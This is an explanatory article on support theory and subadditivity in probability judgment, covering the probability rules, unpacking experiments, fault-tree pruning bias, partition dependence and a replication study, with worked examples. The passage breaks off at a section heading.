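# Support theory, unpacking and subadditivity in probability judgment

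## Wholes, parts and the rule that they must add up

Support theory is an account of how people judge probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set it out in *Support Theory* (1994) to explain a pattern found in many experiments. People tend to judge an event more probable when someone lists the ways it could happen. When they judge each of those ways separately, their estimates usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole event, a result known as subadditivity. The pattern matters wherever an estimate rests on a list, such as a doctor's list of possible diagnoses or a forecaster's list of ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

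Tversky and Koehler compared two groups' estimates of the chance that a randomly chosen American death has a natural cause. One group gave a single probability, and the other gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and any other natural cause. These three categories make up all natural causes, yet their probabilities summed to more than the single estimate. Ignorance about mortality does not explain this, because it may lead to a poor estimate, but there is no obvious reason for the estimate to rise when the same category is divided.

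### Four rules

Probability theory does not allow such an increase, as an invented example shows. In a town where 100 people die in a year, the registrar files each death under a single cause: 30 under heart disease, 25 under cancer, 35 under other natural causes and 10 under accidents and violence. Someone draws one file at random.

**The sum rule** applies to mutually exclusive events, which cannot happen together. For these, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). The chance that the file records a natural death is 30% + 25% + 35% = 90%. Dividing the categories more finely does not change this total. If the registrar moves 12 strokes out of "other natural causes" into their own folder, 23 remain in the original category and the total is still 90%.

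**The complement rule** follows from it. An event A either happens or does not, so the two chances sum to 100%, and P(not A) = 1 − P(A). The chance that the file records an accident or violence is 100% − 90% = 10%. More generally, the chances of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 100% if the set is exhaustive, meaning that one of them has to be true.

**The union rule** handles events that can overlap. Suppose that 40 of the 100 townspeople had heart disease when they died, whether or not it killed them, 30 had cancer, and 12 had both. Adding 40 and 30 counts those 12 people twice, so the rule subtracts them once: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which gives 58%. The union is never smaller than its largest part or larger than the sum of its parts, here 40% and 70%. For longer lists, it is easier to work out the chance that nothing on the list happens and subtract it from 100%.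 If three dangers each have a 10% chance of striking and are independent, meaning that one striking does not change the chance of the others, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore 27.1%, a little under the 30% that addition gives. A sum of parts that exceeds the whole is thus an error only if the parts cannot overlap, so experimenters testing whether people break the rule that parts must add up to the whole must choose their categories carefully.

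**The product rule** applies to steps that must all occur: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lost hiker is in the valley where a team is searching, an 80% chance that the team spots him if he is there, and a 90% chance that he is still alive if they spot him. The chance of a rescue is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps went well. A planner who forgot this and used the overall 40% chance of spotting the hiker instead of the 80% would count the possibility that he is somewhere else twice.

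All four rules assign a probability to an event, regardless of the words used to describe it. Logicians call such a quantity extensional. Tversky and Koehler's paper, subtitled "A Nonextensional Representation of Subjective Probability", instead assigns judged probability, the probability that a person states, to a description of an event.

### Packed and unpacked

In support theory, a hypothesis is a description of an event, so two different hypotheses can describe the same event. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". The first description is packed, because it names the whole without listing its parts, and the second is unpacked, because it lists them. The hypothesis being judged is the focal hypothesis, and the one it competes with is the alternative.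 Unpacking the focal hypothesis generally raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it, because the alternative then seems to include more.

Most lists end in a catch-all, such as "any other natural cause", called the residual. It can cover a few leftovers after a long list or nearly everything. In one of the experiments by Koehler and colleagues, a student was certain to be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For someone judging the chance of economics, the residual is "not economics", which covers the other three subjects without naming them.

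Subadditivity means that the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. If people judge natural causes at 60%, but heart disease, cancer and other natural causes at 25%, 20% and 30%, the parts add up to 75% and the judgments are subadditive. Superadditivity is the reverse. If people judged the parts at 15%, 10% and 20%, the sum would be 45%, less than the 60% for the whole. Superadditivity also covers cases in which unpacking a description lowers its judged probability. Such cases matter to support theory because they contradict its prediction. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski are among those who compared packed with unpacked descriptions and got results that went against that prediction.

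Researchers often express the gap as the ratio of the summed parts to the whole, as in *Deep distortions in faces and places*. A ratio above 1 is subadditive and a ratio below 1 is superadditive. The invented figures for natural causes give 75/60, or 1.25. The prefix confuses people because "sub" describes the whole, which is less than the sum, while the number they notice is the sum, which is too large. Usage also varies, and *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* uses "subadditivity" for an average total of 0.916 for a hypothesis and its complement, which is less than 1.

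When the parts cover every possibility, the whole is certain and nobody needs to judge it, so the test is whether the judged parts sum to 100%. With two parts they usually do, at least on average, a pattern called binary complementarity. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Fintan Costello and Paul Watts summarise evidence that people's estimates for two exclusive and exhaustive events vary around a total of 1, while for an event divided into several parts, the amount by which the sum exceeds the whole grows with the number of parts. An explanation of subadditivity therefore has to account for both its absence with two exhaustive parts and its growth as the number of parts increases.

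### Different people or the same people

An experimenter can collect judgments of the whole and its parts from different people or from the same people, and the choice affects how the result should be interpreted.

In a between-person design, the experimenter randomly assigns volunteers to judge either the whole or its parts, then compares the groups' averages. In the earlier invented example, the people who judged "natural causes" said 60%, and those who judged the three parts gave a total of 75%. Nobody in either group has contradicted himself. A person who said 60% might, if asked, have divided it into 20%, 16% and 24%, and a person whose parts total 75% may well think that 75% of deaths are natural. Random assignment makes the groups about equally knowledgeable about mortality, so the one systematic difference between them is the wording they saw. A gap larger than chance would produce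 is therefore an effect of the description, though respondents cannot notice it because none of them sees both answers. The design cannot show how many individuals the wording affects, because a large shift in a few people and a small shift in everyone can produce the same averages.

In some experiments, different people judge different parts. Koehler and colleagues gave 60 people an embezzlement story with four suspects, exactly one of them guilty. Each person judged the probability of guilt for only two suspects, to avoid prompting them to make the numbers add up. The average judgments for the four suspects totaled 167% before the readers had seen the full evidence.

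A within-person design asks each respondent all the questions, so it can show that one person's judgments contradict each other. But one question reveals the purpose of another. Someone who has just put the probability of death from natural causes at 60% may adjust the estimates for specific natural causes to add up to 60%. Those answers then reflect arithmetic and are little evidence of how the person judges probability.

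Koehler and colleagues got around this in their study of college majors. Their 115 participants, students and staff at Stanford, read that a student at a large Midwestern university had taken a particular course, such as statistics, and judged the chance that the student majored in one of four social sciences. With four courses, this made 16 questions. The researchers mixed up the courses and changed the student's first name from one major to the next. Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals at or below 100%. The average total ranged from 142% for students who had taken modern physics to 218% for those who had taken statistics. The students who had taken a given course differed only in name, which is no sensible reason to change the chance of majoring in economics. The high totals are therefore hard to defend, even though the participants were, strictly speaking, judging different students.

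Judged probabilities can sum to more than 100% even when the same person judges every alternative. Koehler and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment by Robinson and Hastie in which every participant judged how likely each suspect in a crime story was to be guilty. Participants could have made their numbers sum to 100%, but the totals were consistently higher, at roughly 150% even when no clue had pointed to anyone's guilt.

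Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, went further by asking people to judge the whole, then its parts, then the whole again. He gave 32 men with experience of planning searches for lost people a fictional case of a missing hunter. Each estimated the chance that the hunter was inside the search area and the chance that he had left it. Half of them then judged five segments of the area one by one, and the other half judged five ways out of it. For 25 of the 32, the parts summed to more than the figure they had given for the same whole minutes earlier. When asked for the whole again, only 11 raised their figure. Most of the planners therefore gave a total and parts that disagreed, and did not use one to correct the other.

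A study can also combine the two designs. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey about diagnoses, each respondent judged every option on a list, so the researchers could compare the person's total with 100%. Some respondents saw a short list ending in a packed "other" option and some saw a long list that spelled that option out, so the researchers could also compare groups. The totals exceeded 100% with both lists, and by more with the long one. The survey distinguishes subadditivity, a total above 100%, from an unpacking effect, a higher figure for "other" among the people who saw it spelled out.

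### Which answer is wrong

A set of probabilities that obeys the rules is coherent. Incoherence shows that at least one judgment is wrong, but not which one. If respondents put the whole at 60% and the parts at a total of 75%, the whole may be too low because the phrase "natural causes" did not bring enough of the parts to mind. Or the parts may be too high because each one seemed more important than it is when the respondent focused on it. In the invented town, where 90% of deaths are natural, both figures are too low and the parts are closer. In a town where half of all deaths are accidental, both are too high and the whole is closer.

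Probability estimates that add up can still be wrong. Someone can raise the whole to 75%, or multiply each part by 60/75 to get 20%, 16% and 24%, and either set will be coherent. Hill notes that some search-planning software has algorithms that correct for subadditivity, but that they cannot undo any inflation caused by listing the possibilities. A person who puts natural causes at 40%, and the three parts at 15%, 10% and 15%, has added correctly but is still far from the 90% in the registrar's files.

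Exhaustive lists are a partial exception. If exactly one of four suspects is guilty, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so judgments that add up to 167% must be too high for at least one suspect. Even then, the total does not show which judgments are wrong. In most practical questions, such as whether a lost hunter has left the search area, the probability of the whole is not fixed in advance.

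Of the planners in Hill's study who judged the five ways out of the search area, half then raised their estimate that the hunter had left it. The higher estimates may have been more accurate, since searches often fail because the lost person is outside the area, or the list may have inflated them. Hill could not tell which, because the hunter was fictional. Answering that question requires events whose outcome the experimenter eventually learns, such as the time a task took or the winner of an election.

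## The car that will not start: missing and split branches in a fault tree

A list can mislead by what it omits and by how it divides things up. Sixteen years before support theory, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested both effects in *Fault Trees*, using a kind of list that engineers use, the fault tree. They had people judge why a car fails to start, and gave different groups different versions of the tree.

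### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. It starts with the failure under study, called the top event. The analyst writes the possible causes of that event beneath it, then the possible causes of each of those, and stops at events simple enough to estimate directly. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

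Suppose a hospital ward goes dark in a storm only if the grid fails and the backup generator does not start. That is an AND gate, so the product rule applies. If the grid has a 20% chance of failing, and the generator a 5% chance of not starting when the grid is down, the ward has a 1% chance of going dark. The generator does not start if its tank is empty or its battery is flat. That is an OR gate, so the union rule applies.

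The calculation includes only what the analyst drew. If the analyst forgets that a faulty switch can also stop the generator, an OR gate is missing an input and the calculated chance of a blackout is too low. Leaving an input out of an AND gate makes the calculated chance too high, because the failure then seems to need fewer things to go wrong. Analysts often add a residual branch such as "all other problems" to cover forgotten causes, but someone then has to judge how likely that branch is.

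### Missing branches

The full tree for the car had seven major branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischievous acts or vandalism, and all other problems. Each branch listed more specific faults. The tree covers only cars that have failed to start, so the branches' shares must add up to 100%. Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics worked from a tree that lacked three of the seven branches.

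A fault left off the tree belongs under "all other problems". That label has the same wording on both trees but covers more on the shorter one. Suppose, using invented figures, that people given the full tree assign 25 of every 100 cases to the battery, 15 each to the starting system, ignition, fuel and other engine problems, 5 to vandalism and 10 to all other problems. If the researchers remove ignition, fuel and vandalism, the 35 cases in those branches should move to "all other problems", raising it from 10 to 45. If people given the shorter tree assign it 20, only 10 of the 35 cases have moved there. People have wrongly assigned the other 25 to the battery, the starting system and other engine problems.

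Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were insensitive to omissions of this kind. This was true of college students, who might not know much about cars, and also of garage mechanics, who knew that ignition and fuel systems fail. Later researchers called this mistake pruning bias.

Adding up each person's answers would not have revealed the error, because each person divided 100 cases among the branches and the figures had to total 100. In the experiments with four suspects, people could give every suspect too high a probability and produce a total well over 100%. In the car task, any excess given to the listed branches comes out of the residual branch. Researchers can detect the error only by comparing people who saw different trees.

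Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how the tree presented the same faults. Adding detail had only a small effect. Splitting one branch into two had a larger effect. Participants assigned more of the cases to the two halves together than to the undivided branch.

Adding detail to a branch and splitting it both show the reader more of its parts. Extra detail under "defective fuel system" reminds the reader of the ways fuel systems fail, but the reader still gives the branch one number, whereas a split branch needs two. Support theory later treated the missing and the split branch as a single effect, in which a cause gains support when the list names it and loses support inside a catch-all. But if reminders were all that mattered, the added detail should have had more effect than it did, which suggests that the number of separate answers matters too.

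### Why the residual stays too small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for pruning bias:

- **Availability:** people judge by what comes to mind, and a cause that the tree does not name may not come to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** many faults could fit under more than one heading. A corroded cable might be a battery problem or a starting problem. If the branch where someone would have put it has gone, they may file it under one that remains instead of moving it to the residual.
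- **Credibility:** people may assume that whoever drew the tree knew the subject and listed everything important. The residual must then be small.

The credibility explanation is the most favorable to the respondents. Someone who receives a diagram from an expert has some reason to infer that anything missing from it is rare. If that explained the result, the mechanics would have reasoned sensibly from a misleading diagram.

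Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story that came with the tree. In separate tasks, they had people produce causes of the fault, to isolate availability, and sort causes into categories, to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity added to the problem wherever a tree's designer could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Credibility accounted for none of the shortfall, even though the participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like. This is good evidence against the credibility explanation, but it comes from a laboratory cover story. A client may defer more to a tree from an engineering firm with a long record than a volunteer would to a tree in an experiment.

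If availability is the main cause, people who know more should do better, because more of the missing causes will occur to them. The first experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were indeed more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely for what the tree omitted. This fits the 1978 result for mechanics, who showed the bias despite their knowledge. Professional managers in a later replication also gave the residual too little probability. They did better when they extended the tree themselves, so they evidently knew of more causes than they had thought of.

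Availability is a weaker explanation for the effect of splitting a branch, because fuel problems are on the page whether they appear as one branch or two, and nobody has to remember them.

### Equal shares

Partition dependence is the tendency of judged probabilities to shift with the way the possibilities are divided, towards equal shares for the categories shown. Splitting a branch is a case of it, since a branch that becomes two has two shares. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced the effect without a list of any kind. They compared two questions:

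- What is the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week?
- What is the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday?

Both questions concern the same event. The first brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday is hottest or that it is not, and a person with no other information would give each a probability of 1/2. The second brings to mind seven days, and the same person would give Sunday 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich call the first division a case partition and the second a class partition. The equal probability given to each possibility is the ignorance prior.

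They ran five studies. In the one with the Sunday question, 94 people answered questions about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and the stock market. Among people who read the class wording, 49% of answers matched the equal share for the class, such as 1/7 for Sunday, compared with 19% of answers among people who read the case wording.

A simpler explanation of that result could be that class wording makes people give low numbers. Fox and Rottenstreich therefore looked for an event whose equal share is higher under the class wording, and chose the week's warmest day falling on a weekday. Splitting the probability equally among the seven days gives 5/7, or 71%, while splitting it equally between weekday and weekend gives 50%. Answers averaged 72% with the class wording and 61% with the other, so class wording does not simply push answers down.

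In another of the studies, people read part of a letter recommending a job applicant and judged her chance of an offer. The median answer was 40% under the case wording and 23% under the class wording, so people moved towards the equal share even when they had relevant evidence.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, applied the idea to professional practice. Decision analysts often choose a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive events and ask an expert to assign a probability to each. The analyst has considerable freedom in choosing the events. Fox and Clemen showed that the expert's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whichever events the analyst chose, so the choice partly determines the expert's answer. They suggest that the typical expert starts with equal shares and adjusts them too little.

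A weighted average captures the idea. Let n be the number of categories and w the weight that a person puts on equal shares:

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

Suppose a mechanic believes that 30% of cars that will not start have a flat battery, and that w, the weight on the equal share, is 0.4. If the tree has two branches, "battery" and "anything else", the equal share is 50% and the mechanic's answer is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%. If it has five branches, "battery", "starting system", "ignition", "fuel" and "anything else", the equal share is 20% and the answer is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%. The mechanic's belief is 30% in both cases, but the answer moves from it towards the equal share. If the mechanic knew nothing, so that w was 1, the answers would be 50% and 20%.

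The formula also reproduces both main results of the 1978 study. With the invented shares for the seven-branch tree as beliefs and w still at 0.4, the fuel system, at 15%, gets 14.7%. If the tree splits it into two branches of 7.5% each, there are eight branches, so an equal share is 12.5%. Each half then gets 9.5%, for a total of 19%. When the researchers cut three branches, the residual should rise from 10% to 45%, but the formula has it rising from 11.7% to only 37%, because it moves judgments towards an equal share, which is 25% on a tree with four branches. Adding detail inside a branch doesn't change the number of branches, so the formula predicts no effect, which is close to the small effect that Fischhoff and colleagues found.

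When branches are removed from a fault tree, poor recall and the pull towards equal shares both lower the probability people give to the residual category, so a low estimate doesn't show how much each contributed. The Sunday questions can separate the two effects, because people already know the days of the week and poor recall can't explain their answers.

### What replicated

Fox and Rottenstreich's samples were small, from 42 to 144 people per study. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They published the work as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025), which ran the review, none of the data existed when it accepted the plan.

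Ding and Feldman assigned each person to the case wording or the class wording for the whole survey and presented the questions in random order. They had to replace the subjects of two original questions because General Motors had left the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies and the University of Illinois no longer played in the lacrosse league. In the table, the equal share under the case wording is always 50%.

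| Question | Equal share, class wording | Median answer, case wording | Median answer, class wording | Effect found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 14% | 24% | 15% | Yes |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 14% | 20% | 15% | On one of two tests |
| IBM has the day's biggest rise in the Dow Jones | 3% | 10% | 5% | No |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 71% | 60% | 71% | Yes |
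| The applicant gets a job offer | 10% | 70% | 50% | Yes |
| Takes a bet on IBM over a sure $10 | 3% | 21% took it | 24% took it | No |

The last row shows a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's share price rose by more than any other in the index. In the original study, 23% took the bet under the case wording and 11% under the class wording, a difference that barely passed a lenient statistical test. In the replication, slightly more people took the bet under the class wording. The one relevant change was that Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed sum whatever they chose, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich told participants that some of them would really receive what they chose.

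The effects that did appear were mostly smaller than the originals. For the weekday question, the average answers under the two wordings differed by 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original. Only the job question had an effect close to the original, at 0.40 compared with 0.47.

The answers also show that the pull towards 1/2 is weak. If the case wording made people think of two equal possibilities, many should have answered about 50% to the Sunday question. Only 19% of the people given that wording answered within five points of 50%, while 34% answered within five points of 1/7, as if they had counted the days. Under the class wording, 48% did. In the lacrosse question, Ding and Feldman told both groups that the league had seven teams, which Fox and Rottenstreich had not done. This gave the case group the number it needed to work out 1/7, which may have narrowed the gap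 between the groups.

The design may have weakened the effect on the first IBM question, since most people answered other questions before it. Among those who answered it first, the averages were 22% under the case wording and 14% under the class wording, but the wording made no difference among the rest. Ding and Feldman had set a strict threshold for this extra analysis, which the result met on only one of two tests. They concluded that any influence of order was probably very small.

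Whether the replication succeeded depends partly on how the results are scored. Before collecting data, Ding and Feldman decided that support for three or four of the four studies would mean success, and support for one or two would mean a mixed result. They had not decided how to score the study that contained three separate questions, and after seeing the data they decided that two out of three was enough. They also decided then to rely mainly on a test that compares the ranks of the answers. By that test the weather and lacrosse questions pass, three of the four studies succeed, and Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful". By their other test, which compares averages, only the weather question passes, so that study would fail and the result would be mixed by their own rule. FORRT's online atlas of replications also lists the result as mixed, in *Partition Priming in Judgment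 Under Uncertainty*. Ding and Feldman disclosed both late decisions, and the results for the weekday and job questions do not depend on either decision.

Related findings on choices have a similarly uneven record. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people spread money among beneficiaries, and choices across a menu, according to how someone else had grouped the options. In one experiment, people picked sweets from three bowls, and how the researchers had sorted the sweets affected which ones people took. Ding and Feldman note that a 2017 attempt to repeat the experiment found no such effect, while a later registered replication, on which Feldman also worked, succeeded.

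### Remedies

Extending the tree, which helped the managers, is the most direct remedy for missing branches, but it also adds categories, and judgments are biased toward giving each category an equal share. Suppose an analyst adds six rare faults to the seven-branch car tree, and a mechanic believes each causes 1% of failures. With thirteen branches and w still at 0.4, the formula gives each rare fault about 3.7%. Together they receive 22% of the cases, although the mechanic believes they cause only 6%. A longer tree therefore reduces the error from forgotten causes but increases the error from equal shares, and the net effect depends on whether the added causes are important or trivial.

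Other evidence suggests easier improvements. A designer can word the branches so that each fault fits under only one, since ambiguous categories add to pruning bias. Choosing respondents who know the subject also helps, though it does not remove the bias. In their study of groupings, Fox and colleagues found weaker partition dependence among people with more experience telling the options apart.

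Checking that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 100% does not reveal the effect of wording. Ding and Feldman had people judge both, and the average total did not differ reliably from 100% in nine of the ten combinations of question and wording. But the median chance that the applicant would get the job was 70% under the case wording and 50% under the class wording, and the median chance of not getting it was 30% and 50%. The medians summed to 100% under each wording, even though the two groups differed by 20 points about the same applicant.

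Another approach is to accept that the pull toward equal chances exists and try to cancel it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* tries to reduce partition dependence for quantities that vary along a scale, such as temperature. Its model, like the formula above, combines support for the event with a prior belief in equal chances. To see how the cancellation could work, suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow's high has a 10% chance of being at most 15 degrees, 30% at most 20, 75% at most 25 and 95% at most 30. An analyst asks about each as a separate yes-or-no question. With two possibilities per question and w at 0.4, the formula gives answers of 26%, 38%, 65% and 77%.

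All four answers are distorted, but each includes the same 20 points from the pull towards 1/2, and subtracting one answer from the next removes them. The three intervals between 15 and 30 degrees come out at 12%, 27% and 12%, which are too small but in the same proportion as the forecaster's beliefs of 20%, 45% and 20%. Only the two open-ended intervals get too much probability. The forecaster gives 26% to temperatures up to 15 degrees and 23% to those above 30, against beliefs of 10% and 5%.

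The subtraction works only if the pull is equally strong in every question, and the analyst must still correct the two ends. It is also harder to apply to a list of causes. An analyst could have a mechanic judge "battery", then "battery or starting system", and so on down the tree, but each question would add another cause, and mentioning that cause could itself raise the judgment.

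## Causes of death: the experiments and formula of support theory

The formula for partition dependence assumes that a person starts with a settled belief, such as the mechanic's 30% for a flat battery, and that the layout of the tree then biases the answer. Tversky and Koehler's support theory is more radical. They proposed that a person has no probability for a flat battery, or for a natural death, until someone describes it. The description brings evidence to mind, and the person judges its probability by comparing that evidence with the evidence for the competing description. Two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind, and so receive different probabilities.

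### Deaths, children and telephone numbers

The experiment on causes of death is a good test of this idea because the causes it lists are familiar. Adults already know that people die of heart disease and cancer, yet naming these causes still produced a higher total. If each death has only one cause, the categories cannot overlap, so the union rule does not justify the higher total.

The list could still have given a hint. A respondent who is unsure of the figures may raise her answer because she assumes the researcher had a reason to name cancer, as in the credibility explanation of fault trees. If so, subadditivity would mostly be an effect of the questionnaire, and we could learn very little from it about how people weigh evidence.

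Tversky and Koehler tested this by choosing the question at random. Each respondent took the last digit of their own telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated the share of couples with three children. Respondents therefore had no reason to think that the researchers had singled out a category because it was especially common. Hardly any couple has ten or more children, so the true shares for the ten digits add up to almost exactly 100%, but the respondents' estimates added up to more than 100%.

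This control handles the hint well, but it does less to explain why the total is too high. Several of the ten categories are rare, and an estimate for a rare category can be too high by much more than it can be too low. If 1% of couples had seven children, a respondent's estimate could be too low by at most one point but could easily be too high by ten. If people put each family size from five to nine children at 5% when the truth was 1%, those five categories alone would inflate the total by 20 points, whatever the respondents thought about "any other number of children". Models that attribute subadditivity to random error build on this asymmetry.

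Tversky and Koehler also compared questions about the probability of a single case, such as the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to cancer, with questions about frequency in a population, such as how many of a year's deaths were due to cancer. The two have the same answer in different units, yet subadditivity was more pronounced for probability. A plausible reason is that someone thinking about a year's deaths can picture the cancer deaths as a group that has to fit inside the total alongside other groups. A single death has no such groups, so the respondent may only consider how well cancer fits as an explanation.

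Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities does not remove subadditivity. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* extends the effect to events in people's own lives, which one might expect them to count from memory. The parts could add up to more than the whole even when they did not cover all of it. For example, a woman might say that she ate out eight times last month, then report five restaurant dinners and four restaurant lunches, which total nine without counting breakfasts. A researcher's somewhat arbitrary choice of how specific to make the questions can produce widely different reports of the same events.

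### The ratio

Support theory expresses these judgments as a ratio. Let A be the focal hypothesis and B the alternative, and suppose that exactly one of them is true. Each has a support, s(A) or s(B), a number that stands for the strength of the evidence its description brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support can come from data, such as a remembered homicide rate, or from an impression. In an example from Koehler and colleagues, Jim's personality matches the stereotype of an engineering student. The support for "Jim is an engineering major" may be only the strength of that resemblance.

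Supports of 2 and 3 give a judged probability of 40%, and so do supports of 20 and 30. A person with little evidence for either hypothesis can therefore state the same probability as a person with a lot of evidence for both.

Because only the ratio of support matters, a researcher can infer relative support from probability judgments. Dividing P(A,B) by P(B,A) gives the odds, which equal s(A)/s(B). Someone who gives one team an 80% chance of beating a second therefore assigns the first team four times as much support. If the same person gives the second team a two-in-three chance of beating a third, the second has twice the support of the third. The first team then has eight times the support of the third, and the formula predicts that the person will give it a probability of 8/9, or 89%, of beating the third. A researcher can check this prediction without asking anyone about evidence. The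 1994 paper also extends the theory to people who only rank hypotheses, and to people who give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

The ratio alone does not produce subadditivity. That requires an assumption about different descriptions of the same event. Suppose that A is a packed description and "B or C" lists its two parts. Then, in the form the theory has had since 1997,

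s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

With homicide as A, the left-hand inequality, called implicit subadditivity, means that "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" has at least as much support as "homicide". The right-hand inequality, called explicit subadditivity, means that the two kinds of homicide have at least as much total support when someone considers them separately as when they appear together in a list. If both were equalities for every description, support would add up as probability does, and the judgments would be coherent.

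Koehler and colleagues give two reasons why listing the parts should add support. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make ones they already knew about more salient. Reminding people could explain why mechanics gave too few cases to "all other problems" when the fault tree left out ignition faults. It is a poor explanation for cancer, which nobody has forgotten, so salience must be the main reason there. In either case, people seem to form one overall impression of "homicide" rather than judge each kind of homicide and add the results, and that impression leaves out some of the support the parts would contribute.

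### Predictions

Suppose a person judges the chance of A rather than B, and then the chance of B rather than A. The formula gives

P(A,B) + P(B,A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

Binary complementarity means that the two judgments add up to 100% whatever the supports are, as long as both questions use the same pair of descriptions. Adding up complements did not reveal the effect of wording in Ding and Feldman's job question because each wording set up its own pair of descriptions, and the judgments for each pair added up to 100%. The derivation assumes that a hypothesis has the same support whether it is the focal hypothesis or the alternative, and later researchers found pairs of judgments that do not add up to 100%.

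Unpacking the focal hypothesis increases s(A), which adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. Because the fraction is smaller than 1, this raises it. Unpacking the alternative increases only the denominator, which lowers the fraction.

Let A be an event with two parts, B and C, and let D be the alternative to A. The packed descriptions of A and D each have a support of 5, while the unpacked description of A, "B or C", has a support of 7. When people judge B and C separately, each has a support of 4, against 7 for its packed alternative, "not B" or "not C".

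| Hypothesis | Its support | Support of the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, packed | 5 | 5 (D) | 50% |
| "B or C" | 7 | 5 (D) | 58% |
| B alone | 4 | 7 ("not B") | 36% |
| C alone | 4 | 7 ("not C") | 36% |

The separate judgments of the two parts add up to 73%. The same event therefore gets 50%, 58% or 73% depending on how someone asks about it, even though the person judging it knows the same things each time.

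The 23 points can be broken down by comparing the judgments with a benchmark in which combining possibilities loses no support. "B or C" would then have a support of 4 + 4 = 8, and "not B", which covers C and D, would have 4 + 5 = 9. The list "B or C" would get 8/13, or 62%, and each part alone would get 4/13, or 31%, so the parts would add up to the whole. Judging B and C together instead of separately lowers the judgment from 62% to 58%, and packing them into A lowers it further to 50%. Packing the alternatives raises the sum of the parts from 62% to 73%, because B is compared with a "not B" that has less support than C and D have separately, and the same is true for C. In this example, the packed judgment is about as far below the benchmark as the sum of the parts is above it.

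Unpacking A multiplied its support, and therefore its odds, by 1.4. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting point. A hypothesis at 50% would rise to about 58%, one at 5% to 6.9%, and one at 95% to 96.4%. For a rare event the change in points is small, but the estimate still grows by nearly 40%.

If an analyst also unpacks the alternative, and D's support rises from 5 to 7, the judged probability returns to 50%. Kramer (2003), in *Testing the Nonextensionality of Support Theory*, examined questions in which both hypotheses are lists. Detailing all the hypotheses at once raised judgments slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Kramer concluded that support theory extends to these questions, and that when both sides are listed, judgments depend on the event and not its description. The formula suggests a more cautious reading, because unpacking that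 strengthens both sides by the same factor leaves the judged probability unchanged, even though the description still affects each side's support. If unpacking strengthened one side more than the other, the judged probability would change again.

The formula also explains why the excess is absent with two exhaustive possibilities and grows with the number of parts. Suppose that n possibilities have equal support when people judge them alone, and that a packed residual keeps a fraction r of the support of the possibilities inside it. Each possibility then gets 1 / (1 + r(n − 1)), and the total is

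T = n / (1 + r(n − 1))

With two possibilities, "not B" contains only C. If the phrase brings C fully to mind, packing loses no support, so r is 1 and the total is 100%. With more possibilities, r can fall below 1. If r is 0.7, the total is 125% for three possibilities, 129% for four and 135% for seven. If r stays at 0.7, the total can't exceed 1/r, or 143%. But longer lists seem likely to lose a larger share of their support, which could push the total higher.

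According to Koehler and colleagues, by 1997 researchers had also observed the predicted totals above 100% in the judgments of experts such as physicians and options traders.

Part of partition dependence also fits support theory. Someone with no information about next week's weather has equal support for each of the seven days, say 1 each. If they think of all six other days when they consider "not Sunday", its support is 6 and Sunday gets 1/7. If they think of "not Sunday" as a single possibility, its support is 1 and Sunday gets 1/2. The median of 24% under Ding and Feldman's case wording implies a support of about 3.2 for "not Sunday", roughly half the combined support of the other six days. The median of 15% under their class wording implies a support of about 5.7, or nearly all of it.

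### Why a list gets less than the sum of its parts

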